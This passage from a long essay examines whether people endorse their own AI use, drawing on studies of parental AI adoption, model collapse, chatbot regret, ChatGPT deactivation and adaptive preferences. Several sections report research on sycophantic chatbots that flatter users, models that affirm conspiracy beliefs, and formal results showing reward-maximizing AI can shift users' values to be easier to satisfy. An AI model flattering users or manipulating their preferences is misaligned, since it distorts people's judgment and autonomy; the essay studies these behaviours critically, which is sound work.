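The winners of a subscription received $60, a link to the website where they could open a premium account and instructions for cancelling it on time, because the AI company could not give subscriptions as gifts. That probably matters little, since parents thought they were bidding for a subscription. It matters more that the argument depends on the choice between worlds, which was an unpaid survey question. In the social media experiment, unpaid and paid answers differed, and neither was consistently higher.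 Only 33% of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without it, although 60% would have paid to have it removed from their campus. For Instagram, the unpaid figure was higher, at 57% against 46%. The two questions also described different worlds, which may explain some of the gap.

### How strong is the pressure on parents?

The finding that risk information doesn't affect demand held only when parents were also reminded how AI could benefit their child. In the second experiment, which left out the sentence about AI's benefits, the same warning cut parents' bids by $4.22, nearly a fifth of the average.

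The second experiment also produced a result that fits the theory badly. If fear of falling behind keeps demand up, a warning should lower bids least when most other teenagers use AI. Instead, it lowered bids by about $6 when 80% of peers used AI and by about $2 when 20% did.

Parents' own explanations are mixed too. In the first experiment, 458 parents, or 46% of the sample, let their child use AI at least occasionally but would have preferred that no student had it. When the researchers asked why, a fifth of these parents mentioned keeping up with others, which was the most common reason. Others said that they allowed AI only for hobbies and other activities outside school, or that they couldn't control what their teenager did. So about 9% of all parents in the sample described something like the trap in their own words. Bursztyn and colleagues treat the one-in-five figure as a minimum,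 since answers to open questions measure motives imprecisely. The share of parents who feel trapped is probably between 9% and 46%.

A rival explanation is that parents bid more when other teenagers use AI because its popularity suggests that it works. To test this, the researchers told 674 American parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, citing results from their earlier surveys. Parents who saw the higher number rated the product only 0.18 points better on a ten-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance, and were about as likely as the other parents to support a ban. Learning from others therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the rise in bids.

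The later version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, opens with the claim that competition can spread a technology even if most of its adopters would prefer a collective ban. Most of these parents preferred a ban only after the warning. The warning described one result about unrestricted AI, whereas Contractor and Reyes found that students with ordinary AI tools scored higher on later unaided tests. If parents read about both studies, the share who prefer a ban might be closer to 44% than to 57%.

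### Both of her choices can stand

Bernheim and Rangel's ranking counts every choice a person makes, so it could never show that someone who freely adopted an AI system had a better option. It could still show that she prefers a world in which nobody has the product, because that world was never one of her options. Ana uses the tool when Ben does, but she would choose the world in which neither of them has it. These choices don't conflict, so nobody has to discard one of them, correct her beliefs or imagine a wiser Ana.

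This keeps the baseline close to people's own judgment and makes a selection claim specific. The claim is that an AI product is spreading among people who would each give something up for nobody to have it. Usage figures can't show whether that is true, but offering users a paid choice between a world with the product and a world without it could. The claim would be false if they answered as map app users did.

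The judgment has to come from the right people, though. In the homework experiments, teenagers used the AI, but their parents answered the questions. A parent has good standing to decide what to buy for a 14-year-old, but her answer shows what she wants for her child. A 17-year-old who likes having AI explain chemistry to him might choose a different world than his parent would.

The samples are also narrow. The parents all came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. About half of those who reached a question testing whether they understood the bidding got it wrong and had to leave, so the remaining parents are probably more careful than average. School is also an unusually competitive setting, because a better grade for one pupil can push another down the ranking. The woman who talks to a chatbot every night isn't trying to keep up with anyone, and she might well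 want it just as much if nobody else had one.

### Which world without AI?

Answers also depend on what people think would take the product's place. In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young TikTok users how much they would need to be paid to give up one other app for four weeks. Each person answered for a world in which the ban went ahead and for a world in which only they had left TikTok. For all three apps in the experiment, more people valued the app more under the ban than valued it less. Snapchat did not become more valuable on balance when users imagined leaving TikTok alone, but it did under a ban, presumably because friends would move there together.

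A school without AI would change in similar ways. Pupils might ask teachers and classmates more questions, or they might pay someone to write their essays. The researchers asked parents to imagine students learning "the way they used to", which may have led parents to picture a better school than their child would get. The question also offered only two scenarios, so a parent had no way to express a preference for a third, such as schools banning unrestricted chatbots but allowing AI tutors that give hints.

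People can also have preferences about the pace of change. In a small side survey for the social media study, 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. An individual customer can't choose a slower release schedule, just as an individual chatbot user can't choose slower AI development. But it is hard to know how much the iPhone owners would give up for that schedule, because the survey didn't require them to give up anything.

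### The people who would lose

Some people will be disappointed whether a technology is kept or removed for everyone. In the campus experiment, the researchers promised to pay all the other students whatever they needed to leave TikTok, so a student who chose to switch it off would not be making her classmates worse off. A school that bans AI doesn't compensate anyone. Among parents who had read the warning, 43% still didn't want a ban, and some of them may have children who can't get help with algebra at home.

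An average can hide these losses. If 60 people would each pay $10 to be rid of a product and 40 would each need $12 to give it up, getting rid of it is worth $600 in total and keeping it is worth $480. But 40 people want the product, so the selection claim "people don't want it" is false of them. It would be more accurate to say that 60% of users would prefer a world without it and to give the amounts on both sides.

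People may also wish a product away because they want to be rid of competitors. A translator might pay a lot for machine translation never to have existed, even if she now uses it every day. Her position has the same structure as Ana's, but her customers get cheaper translations and would pay to keep them. Machine translation would look like a trap if a researcher surveyed only translators, but it could look beneficial overall if the survey included their customers. Researchers have to use their own judgment about whom to ask, because people's choices can't settle that question.

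### When the harm falls on partners

AI can also leave people worse off when they work together, rather than compete as pupils and job applicants do. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model. Two people make something together, and each can do their part by hand, leave it to AI or do nothing. Doing a part by hand takes effort *c*ₕ and is worth *b*/2 to each partner. Using AI takes less effort, *c*ₐ, and is worth *a*/2 to each. People copy whoever is doing best.

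Model collapse is the tendency of AI models to get worse when developers train them on the output of earlier models. Baumann and colleagues represent it by letting the quality of AI work fall as the share of people using AI, *x*, goes up:

$$a = b - m x$$

The number *m* measures how quickly quality falls. One of their examples has *b* = 4.5, *c*ₕ = 2, *c*ₐ = 1.5 and *m* = 2. Without AI, everyone works by hand and gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The first AI users save 0.5 in effort and lose almost nothing in quality, so others copy them. Quality then declines until half the population uses AI, when *a* has dropped to 3.5. An AI user's part is now worth 1.75 to her instead of 2.25, which exactly cancels the effort she saves, so nobody gains by switching either way. A person who still works by hand gets

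$$-2 + 2.25 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2.25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.75) = 2.25$$

This is less than the 2.5 she had before. Her effort and contribution are the same, but half of her possible partners now contribute less. The AI users do no better than she does, or she would have joined them. Baumann and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever people would have done a task without AI and end up with a stable mixture of human and AI work, provided quality falls as use spreads.

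AI can also raise welfare in their model. With the same numbers but *m* = 0.4, everyone uses AI and gets 2.6, slightly more than before. Welfare also rises when AI does jobs that nobody would bother to do by hand, such as transcribing meetings.

The gloomy result depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that AI work is never better than human work, which is already false for many tasks. The second is that wider use makes AI worse. AI-written text has spread through Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific papers, as Baumann and colleagues point out, but models have kept improving.

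A simpler version of the trap doesn't need quality to fall over time. Suppose AI work is always a bit worse than human work, with *a* fixed at 3.7 and everything else as before. An employee who hands her part to AI saves 0.5 in effort and loses only 0.4 in quality, because her partner bears the other half of the loss. She therefore uses AI whatever her partner does. When both use it, each gets 3.7 − 1.5 = 2.2 instead of 2.5.

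Welfare in this kind of model is the average of what people get, so no outsider judges what is good for them. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) instead assumes that society puts more weight than individuals do on keeping the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. It follows almost directly that individuals use more AI than is best for society. Part of the extra weight represents real benefits to other people, who may need a colleague who can work out what has gone wrong. But if modellers set the weight by their own opinion of what human skill is worth, the result is paternalistic.

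An employer could test for the trap by adapting the campus experiment to an office. Researchers would ask each team member how much she would want to be paid to give up AI for a month while her colleagues kept it. They would then ask how much she would pay, or want to be paid, for the whole team to give it up. If team members wanted to be paid in both cases, they would not be in a trap, however much AI they used.

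## Do people endorse their own use of AI when they think it over?

If an employee would pay to have her whole team give up AI, she objects to her colleagues' use of it. A woman who talks to a chatbot every night has no colleagues to keep up with, but she may object to her own use. She can know every fact about the chatbot, open it at 11 pm because she wants to, and still wish she didn't want to.

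### Wants about wants

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this kind of conflict in 1971. Many animals want things, but people also have wants about their wants, which he called second-order desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for heroin, to understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take any. Frankfurt was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one she acts on.

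Harry Frankfurt compared three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to stay off it. When he gives in, his will isn't free because it isn't the will he wants to have, according to notes from Pomona College. The willing addict is just as addicted but is glad to be. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him. All three might take the same dose every day, so you couldn't distinguish them from a record of their consumption, just as you couldn't distinguish similar kinds of chatbot users from a company's usage figures.

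Most people who use a new product have probably never considered whether they want to be someone who uses it, so they are like the wanton with respect to that product. A study of endorsement therefore needs to separate people who disapprove of their use from people who haven't thought about it. If the two groups are combined, almost any habit, including brushing one's teeth, could appear to spread without endorsement.

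It isn't obvious why a desire about one's own desires should outrank an ordinary desire. The woman might want to be someone who phones her brother and also someone who stops feeling guilty about how she relaxes. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later articles address such conflicts by asking which attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. Some people may not identify wholeheartedly with either desire, so researchers should let them give a mixed answer.

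Frankfurt (2005) warned that judging our own feelings makes it harder to be spontaneous without worry. A researcher who asks someone to examine a harmless pleasure may therefore spoil it, then record the person's loss of enjoyment as disapproval.

### The test in Claude's constitution

Anthropic already uses reflective endorsement as a standard for its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behavior the company wants from Claude. They don't want Claude to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but they accept reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Relying on Claude for a piece of code is fine if the person doesn't want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to become a better programmer.

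Claude usually has to answer before a person has thought her reliance over, so it has to guess whether she would endorse it. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider a separate standard, whether it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in someone's interest. Suppose a woman who relies on Claude for emotional support in the evenings has thought about this and is happy with it. She endorses her reliance, but Claude might still infer that she would be better off with more friends. The constitution recommends giving emotional support while showing concern that the person has other support in her life. That seems a mild response, and Askell and colleagues also warn against paternalism, but they don't say which standard takes priority when endorsement and interest conflict.

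Anyone who wanted to check such guesses would need evidence of what people conclude. Four kinds are available, each with a weakness.

| Evidence | Why it bears on endorsement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after using AI | The person disowns something she did | She may regret the result and not the use of AI |
| Paying for a limit on her own use | She gives something up so that a different desire wins | She may overestimate how much help she needs |
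| A judgment after a break | She has tried living without AI | People who agree to a break may be those who value AI least |
| A judgment after seeing her own record | She knows what she is approving | The way researchers present the record may suggest an answer |

### Regret in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment, such as those where Claude confirmed a delusion or a user handed it one personal decision after another.

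Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to seriously distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues use a doctor's position to illustrate how the potential for disempowerment differs from actual harm. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes what she believes about her own health, but this disempowers her only if the doctor acts against what she considers her best interest. Similarly, a man who has Claude write every message to his landlord has handed over a lot of control, but he may be delighted with the arrangement.

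The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, including expressions of regret. They found signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018% of conversations. Some people had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives, then said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, 0.018% is 18,000 a day. The true number is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

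These expressions of regret are hard to interpret, though. A man whose ex-girlfriend blocks him after reading an AI-drafted message may be sorry about being blocked. He might have been happy with the same message if she had replied warmly. People also regret messages they write themselves, and the study doesn't compare the two.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted or made value judgments against their own values. So a company that selected models purely for thumbs up could favor some behavior that users like at first and later regret.

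AI companies often train models using a preference model, a program that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of these by writing 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generating 32 answers to each, and having it pick the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as the answers in general. Selection by this preference model therefore neither reduced the problem nor made it noticeably worse, although the thumbs up might have suggested it would get worse.

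Measuring regret also misses people who never discover they were wrong. When users came to believe false claims Claude had supported, such as conspiracy theories, most continued to believe them. These conversations also got more thumbs up than average. The users may well endorse what happened, even though they might reject it if they had correct beliefs. Researchers should therefore correct people's beliefs before asking whether they approve of how they use AI.

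Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The new paper suggests that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work fits human values less well. This is a claim about which ways of working competition favors, with people's own values as the baseline. The Claude conversations can't test it, because they don't show whether the users who delegated most also outcompeted others.

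### The appeal of a model that agrees

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people talk to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to treat their actions as justified or to one instructed to treat them as unjustified. After eight rounds, people with the agreeable model were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the responses 9% higher and their own likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. The results were similar when another 804 people read about imaginary conflicts.

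The other model had instructions to find the user's behavior morally unacceptable, so it is no surprise that people would rather go back to the model that sided with them. Their preference doesn't show that they would choose flattery over balanced advice, because the other model didn't offer balanced advice.

Participants rated the model before they learned that the researchers had decided its stance in advance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the flattery. They could have tested this by asking for the same ratings again after the explanation. A lower second rating would have been evidence that the participant did not endorse the kind of help she first preferred.

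The measure of harm relies partly on the researchers' view of what is good for people. In the imaginary conflicts, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, which gave some independent reason to think an apology was due. In the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Others might regret on reflection that a chatbot had made them less willing to save a friendship, but the researchers would have had to ask them to find out.

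In a fairer comparison, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled models: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Of the 500, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the model that agreed. These participants were more likely than the others to say their chosen model understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

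People might stand by that preference, since many choose which friend to confide in for the same reason and see nothing wrong with it. In another of the studies, participants said emotional support mattered more to them from someone close than from AI. This suggests that they don't mainly look to AI for comfort, but not that they object to AI providing it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Most of them had twelve conversations about personal matters with one of the three kinds of model, while a control group had none. People who talked to the agreeable model reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, and their moods did not differ.

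The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers chose topics where uncritical agreement was likely to do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. But users could easily overlook the loss in satisfaction, as the programmers in METR's first trial overlooked their lost time. The researchers did not test whether participants would choose differently after being told about the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend testing whether warnings or prompts to reflect would change which model people prefer.

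### Paying to stop oneself

Suppose a man pays $3 for an app that locks him out of his companion chatbot after midnight. He is spending money to stop himself from acting on one of his own desires. This is better evidence of a second-order volition (a desire about which of his desires he acts on) than a complaint would be, because a willing addict, who endorses his craving, would have no reason to buy the app.

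The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy initiative at the Brookings Institution, describes an experiment of this kind with social media. Researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their use, which they were free to ignore. It reports that 89% of them used the tool, that they spent less time on social media than a control group, and that they were willing to pay to keep it. The researchers estimated that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for about a third of social media use on average.

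That is a large share, but it also means self-control problems don't explain most of people's use. People can also buy limits they don't need. Ek and Samahita (2023), in *Too much commitment?*, gave people a tedious task with tempting YouTube videos available and let them pay for a chance to have the videos removed. Some of those who paid still got the videos, so the researchers could compare what people had offered with what the temptation cost them. A significant share had overestimated their need for the limit.

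The result for social media may not carry over to AI, because people use AI for a lot of work. Many of the software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) reported behavior such as trouble cutting back or getting upset without access. But when they described their everyday work, they rarely mentioned losing control or serious disruption. Even an engineer who is happy with their use may find it hard to cut back, simply because the tool is useful.

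Some people resemble the unwilling addict. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examines users' own accounts of addiction to role-play, artificial companions and endless questions, and of their attempts to recover. These accounts show that some people struggle against their own use, but not how common such people are, because users who are content with their chatbot have no recovery to describe.

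A researcher could offer chatbot users the same choice of limits that the social media users had, but should offer it separately for different purposes, because someone might pay to block late-night conversations but be angry if the tool also blocked her at work.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

People who have gone without AI for a while can compare life with and without it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, and blocked more than thirty assistants in their browsers. They randomly assigned participants to stop for either fourteen days or one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of their conversation topics.

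| Outcome | Fourteen-day group compared with one-day group |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the trial | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | 0.16 standard deviations lower |
| In-person interactions during the trial | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Mood | No significant difference |
| Time spent working | No significant difference |
| Later time on AI, as people reported it | 0.43 standard deviations lower |
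| Later time on ChatGPT, from usage logs | No significant difference |

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations is small. It would move someone from the middle of the group to a point where about 46% are less lonely than she is. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, which could explain part of the change. But about as many people reported little or no change in their social interactions (42%) as reported an improvement (41.5%).

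If people had discovered that they preferred life without AI, they might have used it less afterwards. They said they used it less, but the logs don't clearly show this. People in the fourteen-day group who shared their logs spent 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the trial than in the two weeks before it, but this change didn't differ reliably from the other group's. Only 326 of the 625 participants shared this data, so a modest effect could easily go undetected, and the logs don't cover other AI assistants. It is also possible that people reported the lower use they hoped for. Their answers would then be some evidence that they wanted to want AI less, but poor evidence of how much they used it.

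Zhao and colleagues' trial is also limited because it admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. The median American user in the Stanford team's survey would have given it up for $11.40 a month, so most users in that survey would have qualified. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, and people who use it that much probably value it more. The trial can't show what happens when the people who value AI most go without it. They may rely on it for their jobs or their health, or they may be the loneliest users and have the most to gain from a break.

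Dropouts add some uncertainty. About 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. The fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the one-day group could earn $5.71.

Loneliness is a less controversial measure of harm than willingness to apologize, because almost everyone would rather be less lonely, other things being equal. But participants also lost a tool that most of them used for practical help, so someone could be slightly less lonely without AI and still want it back. The trial's listed outcomes don't include whether participants thought the trade-off was worth it, and the researchers don't recommend giving up AI altogether.

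### Showing people their own chat histories

Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on sycophancy, also led a study that asked people much more directly about their own use of AI. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude upload their chat histories, 140,834 messages in total. A language model picked out the personal questions and sorted them by whether the user had asked for an answer, such as "Make a plan for what I should do this evening", or for help in finding one, such as a request for some options. Participants then looked at charts of their own habits, with examples from their messages.

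Before they saw the charts, only 12 of the 52 people correctly named the role they used AI for most often. They generally underestimated how much they asked AI for answers. Most of them couldn't have endorsed their actual habits beforehand because they didn't know them.

Afterwards, 25 participants said they used AI about the right amount, 23 said they used it more than they would like, and 4 said they used it less than they would like. When asked what they would change, 19 planned to rely less on AI for answers, while 7 wanted to expand their use. One person felt "a little gross" about having asked AI what to do so often. Another said they tend to let AI decide when under stress and go back to working things out alone once life is normal, which sounds like a habit a person could approve of.

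These are people's own judgments of their use, so they are better evidence about endorsement than thumbs up or a loneliness score. They suggest that disapproval isn't confined to a few people who think they are addicted. But they don't show how common it is among users in general, because Cheng and colleagues recruited only people who regularly used AI for personal matters, and 52 of the 139 who qualified completed the study. Even if these 52 were a random sample of such users, the share who use AI more than they would like could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 58%.

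The wording of the charts may also have influenced people. The researchers avoided mentioning any harms of AI, but they labeled requests for answers "Tell me what to think or do" and requests for help "Help me work it out myself". By their definitions, a sick student who has AI draft an email to ask for an extension belongs in the first group, even though she may have known what she wanted and not felt like writing it. Few people would be proud of a chart that described this as being told what to think or do, but she might have been happy with a label like "Save me some typing".

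The study also did not check whether people acted on their intentions. A month later, some of the 19 who planned to change might have been using AI differently, others might have tried and failed, and others might have decided their old habit was fine. Only those who tried and failed would clearly resemble the unwilling addict.

### A more direct test

A better study would start with a broad sample of users and ask whether they had ever thought about their use of AI. Everyone would then use AI for two weeks and go without it for two weeks, in random order. To avoid losing the people who value AI most, the researchers would have to pay some participants far more than $40 a week.

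Participants would next see an accurate record of both periods, including their sleep, work and use of time. A random half would get a description that emphasized what AI had done for them, and the other half one that emphasized what they had missed. After a week to think it over, perhaps with a friend, each person would say whether she was glad to use AI for each purpose. She could also buy a limit on her own use, and the researchers would ask her again a month later. If the description changed most people's answers, the researchers would learn that these people had no settled view.

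Long-term users might approve of AI partly because using it has changed them, so the sample should also include people new to it. The participants, not the researchers, would decide what counts for or against AI.

The test could count against either side. Suppose a critic predicts that at least a third of people who talk to a companion app every night would want to stop or cut down after this process. If only 5% do, and the answer is the same under both descriptions, the critic is wrong about those users. If half do, but still use the app every night a month later, the company can't cite their nightly use as proof that they approve of it.

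## What if using AI changes the preferences that are supposed to judge it?

After a year of using AI, a person may approve of it because using it has changed what she likes. Her approval can be sincere, well informed and carefully considered without showing that AI gave her what she wanted when she adopted it.

The best-known account of a related problem is *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter by the social theorist Jon Elster from a book first published in 1983. It starts with the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare means getting what you want, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't reduce his welfare, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people have adjusted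 in this way to what is possible for them.

AI could produce adaptive preferences by removing options. Suppose all of a translator's clients start to insist on machine drafts, and she comes to feel that translating from scratch was tedious anyway. She may feel this only because she has lost the option. But people who don't use AI can have adaptive preferences too. A student who could never afford a tutor may say that he prefers to study alone, then change his mind when a chatbot offers him free lessons. His older preference is the suspect one, so we can't just trust whatever people wanted before AI arrived.

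### A year of writing with AI

Using a product can change someone's preferences even if she keeps all her old options. Suppose Clara, a writer, assigns these point values to two ways of working.

| | Writing alone | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|
| If she has not used AI | 10 | 4 |
| After a year of using AI | 3 | 8 |

If Clara adopts AI, she ends the year comparing 8 with 3. If she doesn't, she ends it comparing 10 with 4. Either way, she would say she is happy with her decision, so we can't tell from her answer which decision was better for her.

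She may just rate more harshly after the change, so a point may not mean the same thing before and after it. Comparing the 10 with the 8 therefore doesn't show that she was better off without AI.

We also need to know why Clara's rating for writing alone fell to 3. She may be out of practice and write badly without help. If she would still give a 10 to writing alone with her old skill, her tastes haven't changed much, and she may wish she had kept that skill. A researcher should therefore ask her to rate writing alone both with the skill she has now and with the skill she used to have.

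More information won't necessarily settle which preferences should judge AI use. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that informed preference is a reasonable guide when people's preferences change because they learn something. Clara might discover, for example, that AI drafts leave her more time to revise. But preferences also drift, adapt to people's surroundings, or change when people take up a new way of life, and the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. Clara could know every relevant fact in both January and December and still rank the two ways of writing differently each time.

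### Which of her values should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how an AI system would act depending on which set of a person's values its designers told it to satisfy. In the paper's model, at each time step *t*, the world is in a state *s*, the person is in a cognitive state *θ*, and the AI takes an action *a* that can change both. The cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood. The reward function *R*θ gives the value that someone in state *θ* would assign to a step.

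Most models of this kind have only one reward function. With several, the designers must decide which one judges each step. Over *H* steps, they could use the person's initial values, her current values at each step, or her final values:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \quad U_{\text{current}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \quad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

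Suppose a year of using AI permanently changes Clara's values, and an assistant plans for the next ten years. This table shows the totals for her original numbers and for a version in which writing with AI becomes worth 12 to her instead of 8.

| Values that count | Never uses AI | Always uses AI, worth 8 after a year | Always uses AI, worth 12 after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 100 | 40 | 40 |
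| Current | 100 | 4 + 9 × 8 = 76 | 4 + 9 × 12 = 112 |
| Final | 100 | 80 | 120 |

With the original numbers, all three objectives favor leaving Clara alone. If writing with AI comes to be worth 12 to her, an assistant that maximizes her current or final values would get her to adopt it because she gives higher scores after she changes, even though she starts out strongly preferring not to. These totals assume that her points mean the same thing before and after the change, so the assistant may be deciding to change her based on a meaningless comparison.

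Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple case where a person's values can change only once. If her average score after the change would be higher than the best average she could get without it, an AI that maximizes her current values over a long enough period will change her values.

They argue that some existing training methods resemble these objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are closest to maximizing current values. The usual training of chatbots, in which people rate finished answers, is closer to maximizing final values. Developers could therefore unintentionally select systems that make people easier to satisfy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* similarly warns that AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. The resemblance shows that training can reward changing users in this way, but it doesn't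 show whether a particular chatbot does so.

Using people's initial values as the standard can trap them, even though it looks safer. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie values at a time when he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial values pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

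Their other five objectives have problems too.

| What the AI should satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The values the person would have had without AI | The AI gets no credit for helping her improve on them |
| Her current values, without influencing how they develop | Often the AI can only do nothing |
| Her current values, looking one step ahead | It may still pay to influence her quickly, as with clickbait |
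| One chosen set of values, such as those of an idealized version of her | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set of values she could come to have | Often the AI can only do nothing |

No formula using only these numbers could be right every time, because the same numbers can describe a good change and a bad one. Suppose a man rates evenings on the sofa 10 and running 4. After a year with a coaching app, he rates the sofa 3 and running 8. Most people would trust his later values, although his numbers are identical to Clara's. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in their example of an AI that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The influence could look desirable if they changed the story but kept the mathematics the same.

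### Approval from the end of the road

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose several conditions that an AI system should meet while it tries to make someone's life go well. One is reflective endorsement, which they define from the person's final state. If *τ* is everything that happened up to time *T*, and *θ*T is her preferences at that time, the condition is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

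Here *D* measures how dissatisfied she is, looking back, relative to readily available alternatives, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction we will tolerate.

We can measure *D* for Clara simply by subtracting the value of what she did from the value of her best option, using her preferences at the end of the year. If she used AI, *D* is 8 − 8 = 0. If she didn't, it is 10 − 10 = 0. Both decisions pass even if we tolerate no dissatisfaction. The condition can still rule out paths that people come to regret, but we can't use it to decide which of two approved paths Clara should have taken.

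The answer also depends on when we ask. Suppose Clara starts using AI in January and her values change at a steady rate. By the end of March, writing alone is worth 8.25 to her and writing with AI is worth 5, so *D* is 3.25 and she wishes she hadn't started. The two values cross in mid-July, and from then on she approves. A study of Clara would find regret if it ended in spring and endorsement if it ended in autumn. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that endorsement depends on the time chosen, and suggest that researchers could require it over a longer period instead.

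Kanwal and Tran also propose a limit on how far and how fast an AI system may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. If we add up the changes in Clara's two values, AI moved her by 7 + 4 = 11 points. A limit of 5 would rule out her writing assistant, but also the running app. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right comparison depends on the case. For example, an AI tutor's influence might be compared with a human tutor's. They also think that no intervention is an inadequate comparison when someone's existing preferences come from addiction, since leaving those preferences alone may do nothing for the person's freedom.

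### What makes a change acceptable?

If we can't tell from the numbers whether a change was acceptable, we could look at how it came about. Elster contrasts the fox with someone who deliberately learns to want what she can have, which he calls character planning. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) thinks this contrast is important but that Elster never explains it properly. The fox's change is unconscious, but so are the origins of most harmless wants, such as hunger. Nor is a preference acceptable just because it fits what the person wants to want. In Marilyn Friedman's example, a wife wants to have only obedient desires and so suppresses her dislike of washing the dishes, but her wish to be obedient may itself come from her upbringing.

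Colburn argues that an influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning that it explains a preference only while the person doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes adverts for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience wants ice cream. Once people learn about the adverts, they either reject the desire or find another reason for it, so the adverts alone no longer explain it. Likewise, the fox can't believe the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them.

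Researchers could try this on Clara. She says she likes writing with AI because it lets her concentrate on ideas. Suppose the real reason is that the assistant praises every draft it helped with, which is plausible given how much people in experiments liked chatbots that agreed with them. If she learns this and no longer prefers AI, the influence was covert. If she still prefers AI, she must have another reason, and we may not be able to tell whether she had it all along or has just thought of it.

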